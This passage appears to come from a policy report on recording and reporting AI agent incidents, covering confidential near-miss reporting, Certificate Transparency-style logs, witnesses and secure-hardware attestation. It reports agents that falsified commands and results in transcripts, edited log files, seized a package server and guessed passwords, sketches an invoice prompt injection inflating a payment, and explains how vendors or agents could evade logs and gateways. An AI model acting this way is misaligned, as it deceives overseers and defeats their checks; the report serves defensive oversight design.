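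The 10-day deadline is worth copying because it can start when the person *should* have known. A developer that left its transcripts unread for months, as Anthropic did, could lose the waiver, so developers would have a reason to search their logs regularly. The deadline in California's SB 53 starts at discovery, which gives them much less reason to look.

### Whether a report should be usable in court

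The main objection to SAFE is that a company could help build a case against itself. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." A plaintiff could therefore seek the preserved evidence through discovery, and the company could no longer let its logs expire. Cautious lawyers would probably advise a company to report as little as possible, as many already do after a data breach.

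Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but he was presumably hearing mostly from those that had chosen to join. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which stayed out, had the most to lose from a detailed record of their agents' break-ins, though they may have had other reasons, including Nvidia's leading role in the alliance.

The best reply to the objection is that victims should keep their rights. If the vendor's agent had deleted the retailer's customer table, the retailer should not lose its claim just because the vendor reported it to SAFE. Immunity from such claims would also remove much of the vendor's reason to pay for safeguards.

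Aviation's reporting rules support this reply more than critics of SAFE suggest. The FAA waives only its own penalties and excludes accidents, so the waiver doesn't take away an injured passenger's right to sue. A faithful copy for AI agents would protect reports of near misses from regulators' fines and leave incidents to the ordinary law. When the retailer's database blocks the deletion, nobody has yet suffered a loss, so protecting the vendor's report takes nothing from anyone.

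Keeping such reports confidential could still hurt a later victim. Suppose the vendor reports the refused command in March, fixes nothing, and in May its agent deletes another shop's customer table. The second shop's lawyers would want the March report because it shows the vendor knew of the danger. One answer is to protect the vendor's written analysis but not the log or the fact that the vendor knew, much as Schwarcz and colleagues proposed for data breaches. This would make reporting less risky for the vendor without hiding the evidence the second shop needs most.

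GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trying out legal protection for early and candid reports, combined with mandatory reporting of near misses, independent investigation of serious events, and rules on which data developers must keep. The combination is better than immunity alone, because a company that expects nobody to discover a near miss gains nothing from a promise of immunity. Flores thinks it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to grant AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes. He is probably right about incidents with victims, but a small trial limited to near misses would require a much smaller concession from lawmakers.

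Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This would give a company a financial reason to report even when it feared no penalty. But someone would still have to detect withheld reports, or a company that stayed silent would get its deposit back.

A closer copy of ASRS would take reports directly from employees. Pilots don't need their airline's permission to write to NASA, whereas under SAFE a company would decide what to send. With direct reporting, OpenAI's on-call staff could have told an independent agency about the June message board, when otherwise only executives could warn outsiders. Wei and Heim suggest that AI might need several reporting systems, including separate ones for different kinds of employees. An employer could often guess who filed a report, since few people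 would have seen the alert, so the law would need to protect employees from being fired as well as from official penalties.

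## Public append-only logs, from web certificates to agent actions

Confidential reporting covers only the failures that someone decides to report. Companies that issue security certificates for websites have much less choice, because the main web browsers reject certificates that are missing from public logs. This system, called Certificate Transparency, is the best working example of a log that catches misconduct by the companies that have to use it. Several projects in 2026 copied parts of its design for AI agents, but nothing yet rejects unlogged agent actions the way browsers reject unlogged certificates.

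### What a web certificate does

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to encrypt their data for the bank, not an impostor. The bank proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that links its web address to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority issues this file after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers come with a list of accepted authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any website, so a bank with excellent security can still be harmed by a mistake at an authority it has never dealt with.

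In June 2011 a hacker broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on July 10 issued a false certificate for Google's addresses. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports that DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19, revoked the false certificates it could find and had a security firm investigate. By the end of July it thought it had contained the problem. The public learned of the break-in on August 29, after an Iranian user posted on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser.

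By then somebody had used the Google certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had not revoked it earlier because its records did not contain it. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT eventually listed 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports that DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the servers the hacker had taken over, and that there was evidence of tampering, so a lack of suspicious entries did not show that a server was safe. Since nobody could tell which of DigiNotar's certificates were genuine, browser makers had to stop accepting any of them.

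DigiNotar had an obvious reason to keep quiet in July. A certificate authority sells little besides trust, so DigiNotar's loss from reporting (*R*) may have been nearly as large as its loss from exposure.

### How the logs work

Google engineers began designing Certificate Transparency later in 2011. In their system, authorities submit certificates to public logs run by several organisations, including Google and Cloudflare. Anyone can read the logs, so Google can look for certificates for google.com that it never ordered. Log operators could also be dishonest or hacked, so the design lets outsiders check the logs too. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains the mathematics, which is essentially the same in the older version that logs use today.

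Public append-only logs are built on hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes an old entry, every later hash changes. A person who has kept only the latest hash can detect the change by recomputing the chain. But proving that one early entry belongs to a chain of a million takes about a million hashes, one for each later entry.

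A Merkle tree needs far fewer because it combines hashes in pairs. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses two-digit ones. The four certificates are the numbers 12, 26, 31 and 46. To hash a certificate, we multiply it by 7, add 3 and keep the last two digits, so 12 becomes 87. To combine two hashes, we add three times the left one to seven times the right one and again keep the last two digits.

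```
                  13
               /      \
            56          35
           /  \        /  \
         87    85    20    25
         |     |     |     |
Entry:   12    26    31    46
```

The number at the top, 13, is the root hash, and it depends on all four certificates. If the operator changed 31 to 32, the root would become 60. The operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time, and publishes them as a signed tree head, which commits the operator to one exact list.

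Now suppose a browser has certificate 31 and needs to check that the log contains it. The operator sends two numbers, 25 and 56. The browser hashes 31 to get 20, combines 20 with 25 to get 35, and combines 56 with 35 to get 13. Since 13 matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require the browser to see the other three certificates.

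Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairs, so proving one entry takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Proving the first entry in a hash chain of the same length would take about 34 million bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log held just 12 and 26 last week, and an outsider kept its root, 56. The operator now sends one number, 35. Combining 56 with 35 gives 13, today's root, so today's log must start with the same two certificates in the same order. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

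Cheating the toy version would be easy, since anyone can work backwards from a two-digit answer. Nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest operator can pass all these checks by keeping two logs. Suppose 31 is a false certificate for google.com. The operator shows its victims the tree above, whose root is 13. It shows Google a tree with the harmless certificate 32 in place of 31, whose root is 60. Each tree is internally consistent, so the victims see proof that the certificate is public while Google finds nothing wrong.

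Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave the solution out of their standard. The attack fails if the victims and Google compare the roots they received, because two different signed roots for a log of the same size prove that the operator lied. A witness can make the comparison for them. It stores the log's size and root and asks for a consistency proof whenever the log grows. It signs the new root only if the proof is valid, and it never signs two different roots for the same size. If browsers accepted only roots that several independent witnesses had signed, the operator would need those witnesses' help to deceive anyone. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for agent logs, takes this defence from earlier research by Syta and colleagues.

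As a simpler protection, browsers generally require each certificate to come with signed receipts from at least two logs, so hiding a false certificate would take two dishonest log operators.

### What the logs caught at Symantec

In September 2015, Google found a certificate for its own domains that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it. According to SecurityWeek, Google discovered it in the public logs. Chrome had required logging since January of that year, but only for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks.

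Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google's staff then found several more in a few minutes, using only the public logs (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec audited again and announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Its first report had covered less than 1% of the certificates it eventually disclosed.

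This doesn't show that Symantec was hiding the rest. Sleevi complained that the company could not work out the size of its own problem, even after an audit. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in July 2026, when its first search of its transcripts missed the January break-in. The difference is that outsiders could check Symantec's count, and did so within weeks.

Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 1, 2016. In its incident report, Symantec accepted that public logging could be effective if domain owners monitored the logs.

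A separate case began in January 2017, when a post on a Mozilla discussion group questioned more of Symantec's certificates. Google reported in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) that the investigation found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. Google did not say the case was discovered through the logs, so the logs deserve only part of the credit for Chrome's decision to distrust Symantec's certificates.

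Google phased out all certificates from Symantec's old system. In April 2018, Chrome began rejecting those issued before June 1, 2016, when logging became compulsory for Symantec. It began rejecting the rest in October 2018. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how early versions of the October release covered affected websites with a full-page warning. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of building a new system. Losing the business was a far heavier penalty than the $1 million fine in California's SB 53, and Google did not have to go to court to impose it.

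### Why the browser matters

The logs don't detect anything by themselves, and a dishonest authority would never choose to log a certificate that incriminates it. Authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. Chrome extended its logging requirement to all new certificates in April 2018, and Firefox's desktop version adopted a similar one in February 2025. A website with an unlogged certificate loses visitors because they see error messages, so its owner has good reason to buy from an authority that logs.

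Most remedies for underreporting change a company's incentives to report but still let it decide whether to do so. Browsers remove the benefit of hiding a certificate by rejecting any that isn't logged. If today's rule had applied to DigiNotar's hacker, browsers would have rejected the Google certificate unless it was logged. Once it was logged, Google could have seen it within about two days, since logs now have up to 24 hours to add an entry and up to another 24 before they must show it. The certificate actually remained valid for seven weeks.

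Two other features make certificates unusually easy to police. The log contains the certificate itself, which the browser can compare with the one it received, so an entry cannot misdescribe what it records. Domain owners also know which certificates they ordered, so they can recognise a false one, and they have a strong interest in finding it. An entry in an agent's log, by contrast, only describes something that happened elsewhere, and often nobody outside the vendor knows what the agent was supposed to do.

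### Deleting a day from an agent's log

*halo-record* is an open-source package that applies part of this design to agents. A vendor installs it in an agent, and it records each tool call, model call, approval and use of data. The records form a hash chain. Checking the chain requires no secret key, so a customer with a copy can do it without the vendor's help.

But the vendor can recompute the chain just as easily. Suppose its agent produces 400 records on Monday, 380 on Tuesday and 410 on Wednesday, and the agent deletes a customer's table on Tuesday. On Thursday the vendor removes Tuesday's records, links Wednesday's first record to Monday's last one and recalculates Wednesday's 410 hashes. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured similar software at about 44,600 records a second on one processor core, so the recalculation would take about a hundredth of a second. The customer receives 810 records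 whose hashes all match.

Now suppose an outside witness has stored the record count and the latest hash at the end of each day (the hashes here are invented and shortened).

| End of day | Stored by the witness | In the vendor's rebuilt chain |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 400 records, 7c41 | 400 records, 7c41 |
| Tuesday | 780 records, e09b | Nothing from Tuesday |
| Wednesday | 1,190 records, 52da | 810 records, b318 |

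The customer can see that 380 records are missing. The vendor could replace them with 380 harmless ones to restore the count, but the hashes would still differ. The witness can't show what was in the missing records, but the vendor now has to explain why they are missing.

A vendor that runs its own witness can rewrite the stored hashes too, so its customers gain nothing, as Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, plans to fund it through a paid witness service. If vendors pay for that service, the witness will depend financially on the companies it checks, as Irregular did in the summer of 2026. This is less worrying for a witness than for a tester, because finding a missing hash requires arithmetic rather than judgement.

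If a witness stores a hash only once a day, the vendor can rewrite that day's events until the hash is stored. Storing one every minute would leave the vendor a minute at most. The newest records are always the most exposed. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that a chain still passes every check after losing its latest entries, because the remaining links are intact.

Buyers could compare vendors' logs more easily if all vendors used the same format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif submitted the first version in March as an individual, and it does not represent the IETF's consensus.

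One good idea in the draft is to record some actions before they happen. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the log would need one entry before the agent changes a database and another afterwards with the result. In the retailer's case, the first entry would show that the agent was about to delete a table, and the second would show that the database rejected the command. If the vendor's software left failed commands out of the log, the first entry would remain without a result, and an auditor could ask what happened. Under the draft, each session would also end with a count of its records and a hash covering them all, which the vendor could send to a witness.

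### What a witness can't fix

A witness can't help if the vendor's software never recorded the refused deletion. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains that "a line never written leaves no gap in a chain." The page for halo-record acknowledges that an operator can fail to write a record, but still says that checking against a witness gives a "completeness verdict." That phrase overstates the result, because the check shows only that nobody removed records after the witness stored their hash.

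Many records go missing without any dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that its log lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by agents' scaffolding and found that 33 would mislead a reader. In 27 of those, the scaffolding had left out tool calls. All but two of the 33 came from one coding agent, SWE-agent, so the problem may be much rarer elsewhere. But a buyer can't tell from the chain whether their own agent has it.

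One partial solution is to number events as they pass a checkpoint. In *HANSARD* (2026), separate software records events at the points an agent must use to act, such as tool calls and messages to other agents, and numbers the events on each channel in order. If event 417 is missing, a reader can see the jump from 416 to 418. This works only on channels the software monitors, and only if the vendor cannot alter the software, which is one reason some designers use secure hardware.

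Another solution is to get a second record from whoever received the request. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the receiving service signs a receipt for the agent's action. The retailer's cloud company could issue one for the refused deletion, and the vendor could not alter it. But the operator of the receipt log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. An inclusion proof shows that a given receipt is in the log, but not whether the operator left others out of its answer. The paper's suggestions include downloading the whole log and searching it, or sending each receipt to several independent logs.

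Two separate records can sometimes be used to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose the vendor's log lists 90 actions, the cloud company's lists 80, and 72 appear in both. The vendor's log contains 72 of the 80 actions in the cloud company's log, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all actions, there were about 100. The two logs together list 98, so about two are missing from both. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

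*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* tests when two logs can be used to estimate how many agent actions are missing from both. When the logs shared an exact ID for each action, the estimated range contained the true number about 95% of the time. This fell to 19% when the chance of losing a record depended on what the action was. A vendor that left out only embarrassing actions would create this problem, so the method is much better for finding faults in an honest vendor's logs than for catching a dishonest vendor.

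The other problem is that entries can be false when they are logged. The documentation for *arcaeon ledger*, another open-source log, warns that "a tamper-evident record of a hallucination is still a hallucination with a checksum." Deliberate falsehoods, such as the false commands and results that OpenAI's agents put in their transcripts, would also still be false in a tamper-evident log.

Some designers claim more for their logs than the logs can prove. *Mandato* (2026) states that an auditor can use the log, its periodic checkpoints and public keys to verify completeness without trusting the operator. That can be true only of decisions that its software recorded. Zhao sets a better test for vendors that call their logs complete and tamper-proof. Another party should hold the hash that the auditor checks the chain against, and the auditor should compare the log with a record that the agent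 did not write. Even then, Zhao notes, the auditor can't rule out events that no second record covers.

### Publishing hashes to protect privacy

Certificates are meant to be public, though logging them reveals the names of some websites that companies would prefer to keep private. Agent logs are much more sensitive. The retailer's log might contain customers' names, orders and addresses, so nobody could publish it in full.

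The usual way to protect sensitive data is to publish hashes and keep the content private. A halo-record witness receives only a count and a hash. The records themselves contain hashes and short summaries of the agent's inputs. The software tries to remove personal data and passwords from the summaries by looking for common patterns, so it may miss unusual ones. *Mandato* replaces sensitive values with hashes, and the company can reveal a value later if an auditor needs it. The auditor then hashes the value and checks that the result matches the recorded hash.

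A hash hides a long document well, but an attacker can recover a short, predictable value by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. A computer can do this for all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, for example. The standard remedy is to add a long, secret random number to each value before hashing it. Sharif's draft requires the log to contain hashes instead of raw inputs and outputs, but it does not require adding a random number.

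Hashing also makes a log less useful to investigators. Under Sharif's draft, the entry for the refused deletion would name the database tool but give only a hash of the command. The retailer could not tell from the entry which table the agent tried to delete. If the vendor had thrown away the original command, nobody could find out except by guessing the command. Nian and colleagues identified this problem in logs that leave out a command's arguments, and the privacy rule would make every log in this format have it. Vendors could avoid it by encrypting the original commands and keeping them for a fixed period.

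European law sometimes gives people a right to have their data erased, but erasing an entry breaks the chain. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the time and original hash and gives the reason for the erasure. But a tombstone's outcome field always contains "success," because it refers to the deletion. If the vendor replaced the refused command with a tombstone, the log would no longer show that anything had been refused. A vendor might be tempted to cite personal data as grounds for erasing entries it wants gone. A witness would still hold the old hash, but that alone can't show whether the erasure was justified.

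### What it costs

Chaining and signing records adds too little computing time for customers to notice. In *AuditWeave*'s tests, writing a chained record took about 22 millionths of a second, 93 times as long as adding a plain one to a list in memory. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured about a tenth of a millisecond to sign a record, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical request over a network.

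Proofs also stay small. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the design of certificate logs to agents' actions, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only about 3 kilobytes of proof.

Outside checking takes the most resources, and many systems leave it out. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) measures a system that stores signed records of an agent's permissions, and acknowledges that the system has no public log or witness. Someone also has to read the entries. Google has staff who look for false certificates, and smaller website owners can use monitoring services. The retailer would need a similar service that could check the entries against what its agent was supposed to do.

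### Who could refuse an unlogged agent

Kuan told Help Net Security that vendors adopt halo-record voluntarily "because it closes deals." That may become true, but Kuan also said most users so far were engineers and security researchers trying it out. Vendors with the most to hide are the least likely to log voluntarily.

To do what the browser does, an organisation would have to see an agent's action before it took effect and be able to refuse it.

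| Who might refuse | What it could refuse | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment network | An agent's payment, if no public log has recorded it | Everything except payments |
| Tool provider, such as the retailer's cloud company | A command that no public log has recorded | Tools from providers that don't take part |
| Insurer | Cover for a vendor without a witnessed log | Any event the vendor never logged |

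The tool provider comes closest. Suppose the retailer's database will not process a deletion command unless the agent presents a signed receipt from a public log for the hash of that exact command. The agent would have to log the attempt before it knew whether the attempt would succeed, so near misses would be logged too. The database would also compare the hash with the command it received, so the entry could not describe a different command. This would restore much of what makes certificate logs reliable. But the agent's reasoning could still be false, and so could its message to the retailer that the clean-up was done.

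Cloud companies have little commercial reason to go first, because a customer whose agent stops working may move to a competitor with no such rule. Several of the largest also sell their own agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* objects to relying on CloudTrail, Amazon's service for logging activity on its cloud, because the integrity checks depend on trusting Amazon. Trusting Amazon is fine when the dispute is between a retailer and an unrelated vendor, but not when Amazon is a party to it.

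Payment networks may be better placed to impose a rule because there are few of them and the card industry already makes merchants accept breach investigations as a condition of taking cards. Insurers can influence many more kinds of action, but they act much later. They could refuse to cover a vendor without a witnessed log, or refuse to pay a claim if records were missing. Kuan says insurers are starting to ask about such logs and that AIUC-1, a standard for companies selling agents, now requires tamper-evident ones.

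A vendor could also make its own software block any decision that has no stored record. *No Decision Without a Record* studies a checkpoint that does this between an agent and its tools. A fault in the logging system can then stop the agent from working. The checkpoint protects an honest vendor from gaps in its own log, but a dishonest vendor could switch it off.

Google phased in its rule, applying it in Chrome to one type of certificate in 2015, Symantec's in 2016 and every issuer's in 2018. Cloud companies could similarly start with a few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a live database, where customers might welcome an extra check.

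Even a universal rule would have done little about the break-ins of 2026, because it depends on agents identifying themselves and asking for permission. OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws, which can let an agent bypass such checks. Google's model guessed a company's passwords, and a server would not require a receipt from what appears to be an employee logging in.

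## Recording agent actions where neither agent nor operator can edit them

Since even a tamper-evident log can contain false entries, a buyer also needs to know who wrote each entry and who could have interfered with it. Suppose the retailer asks its agent to pay a supplier $125, but the invoice contains a hidden instruction to add $1,000 to every payment, so the agent tries to send $1,125. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack much like this one. Software could record the payment in four places.

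| Place | What the record could show | Who could omit or falsify the entry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The instruction, the invoice, the agent's reasoning and the payment request | The agent or the vendor |
| A gateway that every tool call must pass | Every request, including refused ones | Whoever runs the gateway, or an agent that gets round it |
| The bank | Payment orders that reached it | The bank |
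| Secure hardware | Whatever the program inside it records | The program's author, the chip's manufacturer, or someone who can tamper with the machine |

The agent's own program has the most information, but the vendor controls it and the agent may be able to alter its log files, as OpenAI's agents often did. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to a logbook written by a flight crew and writes that any self-report is weak because the party giving evidence is also the one under suspicion.

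A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. In the design proposed in *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), the gateway signs a receipt for each call, recording the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the request and the result. The paper argues that an agent therefore "cannot perform an undetected operation." But an agent with its own internet connection and a stolen bank password could make a payment without going through the gateway. It could also take control of the gateway, as OpenAI's agents did with the company's package server.

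Near misses are easiest to record at a gateway. If the gateway refuses the $1,125 payment because it exceeds a limit, the bank never receives it. But a vendor that runs the gateway can delete the record of the refusal, so it is better for the retailer or a third party to run it.

The vendor would find the bank's record hardest to falsify. Hugging Face's own records were useful for the same reason after the July break-in. But the bank's record shows only an order for $1,125, not the retailer's request for $125. To find the error, someone has to compare it with the original instruction.

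Secure hardware protects whichever program runs inside it, which could be the agent, the gateway or just the logging software. It doesn't provide any new information about the payment. The retailer can use remote attestation to check which program is running inside the hardware.

### How remote attestation works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process in detail. It has four main steps:

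1. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a secure enclave. It encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. The cloud company's staff and software can't read the key.
2. As the software loads, the machine computes a hash of each layer, from the firmware and operating system up to the program itself. These hashes are called measurements.
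3. The processor signs the measurements with a private key that it derives from secret numbers fixed in the chip during manufacture. The signed report includes a random number chosen by the person checking, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The person checking uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. They then compare the measurements with those of the published code.

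Suppose the published version of the gateway has the measurement e41c (an invented, shortened hash). If the vendor deletes the line of code that records refused payments, the measurement changes, for example to 09ab. The retailer sees the mismatch and can refuse to let the gateway handle its money.

The last step requires reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file. Without them, the retailer can tell that the software hasn't changed but can't tell what it does. The retailer can leave the compiling to an auditor, and one honest person who publishes a different result can expose a substitution. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's lowest-level software, because its source code is secret. But that software is the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter it to deceive one of them.

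Sokolov tested a way to tie an attestation to a particular action by putting a hash of the action's recorded outcome and a fresh random number into the signed report. The check accepted a valid report and caught a changed model measurement, a reused report, and a false outcome attached to a valid report. But the experiment ran on an emulated chip with a stand-in for the model, so it shows only that the procedure can work.

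### What an attestation leaves unproved

A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip of a particular kind loaded this exact program, provided the chip's keys are still secret. It doesn't prove that the program records everything. If the published gateway software never records refused payments, it will still pass every check. An agent's abilities can also change while its program stays the same. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an attested agent "can still silently acquire tools."

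An attestation also can't prove that no second system exists. The vendor could run one agent in secure hardware and another on an ordinary server, which makes half the payments without recording them. The attested agent's log would still be accurate, and its hashes would all match.

The bank could stop the unrecorded agent from spending money from the retailer's account by accepting only payment orders signed with a private key that belongs to the attested software. An enclave can create a pair of keys at start-up and include the public one in its signed report, which shows that the matching private key belongs to that software. The unrecorded agent could still run, so every other bank or service it could use would need the same rule.

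Secure hardware is harder to apply to the model, because the retailer's vendor rents the model from another company. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds that secure hardware suits agents that run open models on machines the vendor controls. If the agent calls a model over the internet, the company serving the model would have to change its own systems, which the paper considers "typically infeasible for large services." The vendor could therefore prove which gateway handled the $1,125 request but not which model made it, though the gateway matters more for establishing that the request happened.

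### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known public use of this method is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, which handles AI requests too demanding for a customer's phone or computer. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to "running publicly listed software." Apple also promised to publish every version of the software it put into service and to list each one in a public append-only log.

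The customer's device therefore acts like a browser that rejects unlogged certificates. This is a much stronger protection than a published audit, because it works even if the customer has never heard of attestation.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any special access that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. Researchers can use Apple's tools to inspect each release, check that the log is consistent and run the software on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). But Apple released source code for only some components, so researchers have to work out what the rest do from the compiled code, which takes much longer.

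Customers still have to trust Apple, since it designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers. Apple also built the system to keep customers' requests private, and even error logs must not weaken that privacy. This makes it a poor model for recording what an agent did with a particular request.

The public list of software versions would be useful for agents, though. If the vendor listed every version of its gateway and attested to the one in use, an investigator could later find out which version handled the $1,125 payment and whether it should have recorded refusals.

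### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluations

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outsiders tested one of its models without showing Google the questions. Evaluators normally send their questions to the company's servers, where the company could train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but companies rarely hand over the weights of their best models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes secure hardware as a way to protect both the questions and the weights.

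The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran tests. AVERI used questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, software that lets each side upload its material to the enclave and runs code only after both sides have approved it.

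The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, though the partners call it "frontier class." It ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip (GPU), both with secure modes. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried an earlier version of the method in 2024, but they used a public model and public data, so neither had secrets to protect.

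Trask and colleagues report that both tests ran but give no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. They put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it themselves. The legal agreements and code review were a bigger burden.

The pilot fell short of the full procedure in ways that all favoured Google. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and the evaluators could neither inspect it nor use PySyft's automatic check that hidden code can't send data out. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build needs a private signing key. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

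The promise that Google could not see the questions therefore depends partly on trusting Google. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work there, acknowledge that the verification arrangement increases this dependence. That seems acceptable for a first trial among willing partners. A regulator investigating Google would need to see the hidden code and have someone else verify the report.

### Attested audits and agents

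A test result is more useful to customers who know that it applies to the model they are using. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets them check this. An auditor loads a test and a developer loads a model into an enclave, which publishes a signed result in a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, each reply comes with a signed statement linking the reply to the audited model and its score. The paper suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements in court to prove that an audited model was driving.

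The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Its secure hardware, called an enclave, could not use a GPU, so it was about 100 times slower than an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the processor without an enclave.

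They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51% on a knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. An audit of a compressed copy may therefore misrepresent the model that customers use. They expected a version with secure GPUs to avoid this problem for models that fit on one GPU.

Bodea and colleagues had such GPUs for their system, Omega. Omega also comes closest to what the retailer needs. Its agents have no direct network access. Every message to a tool or another agent goes through a controller that checks it against a policy, and Omega logs the decision. For the altered payment, they suggest a policy of asking the user before any transfer. The retailer would see a request for $1,125, and if the retailer refused it, the log would record the near miss.

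| What the researchers measured | Added time or cost |
|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues: benchmarks without a GPU | 2.2 times the cost of a comparable processor without an enclave |
| Bodea and colleagues: an agent's tasks on test websites | 7% more time per step than ordinary virtual machines, 36% more than containers (a lighter way to separate programs) |
| Bodea and colleagues: running the model on a GPU | Less than 3% |
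| Bodea and colleagues: attestation | 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, mostly reusable, plus about 0.2 seconds for each task's input and output |

A delay of a few seconds hardly matters when paying suppliers, so computing overhead is no longer a good reason to avoid secure hardware. A more serious problem is that Omega's prototype lacked the hardware barrier meant to keep agents away from the controller and its log. The team ran its speed tests without the barrier and estimates that it would slow agents by at most 0.03%, but nobody has yet shown that it would stop a capable agent from tampering with the log.

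Bodea and colleagues also used software to prove mathematically that a customer who checks Omega's report can trust that a genuine copy of Omega produced the result. The proof assumes that the chips' own attestation works correctly.

### Who owns the machine

In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that this assumption can fail when someone with physical access to a server gets round the chips' protections and extracts secret keys. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the latest of these attacks, TEE.fail, as cheap, simple and effective against the newest protections from all three chipmakers. An operator who obtained a chip's signing key could use it to attest that a program had run when it had not.

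AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix because its product does not cover physical attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel likewise said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its view that such attacks were out of scope. The Hacker News also reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

That answer is reasonable for the usual customer, who wants protection from hackers or a curious cloud administrator. Few such people can open a server in a guarded data centre unnoticed. Schneier points out that secure enclaves separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. But with an agent's log, the operator may be the party under suspicion. If the operator is a vendor that keeps the server in its own building, it has a motive to tamper with the machine and as much time as it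 needs.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several kinds of secure hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. Using chips from two manufacturers protects against a flaw in one product, but it would not help much against the machines' owner, because an owner who can open one machine can probably open both.

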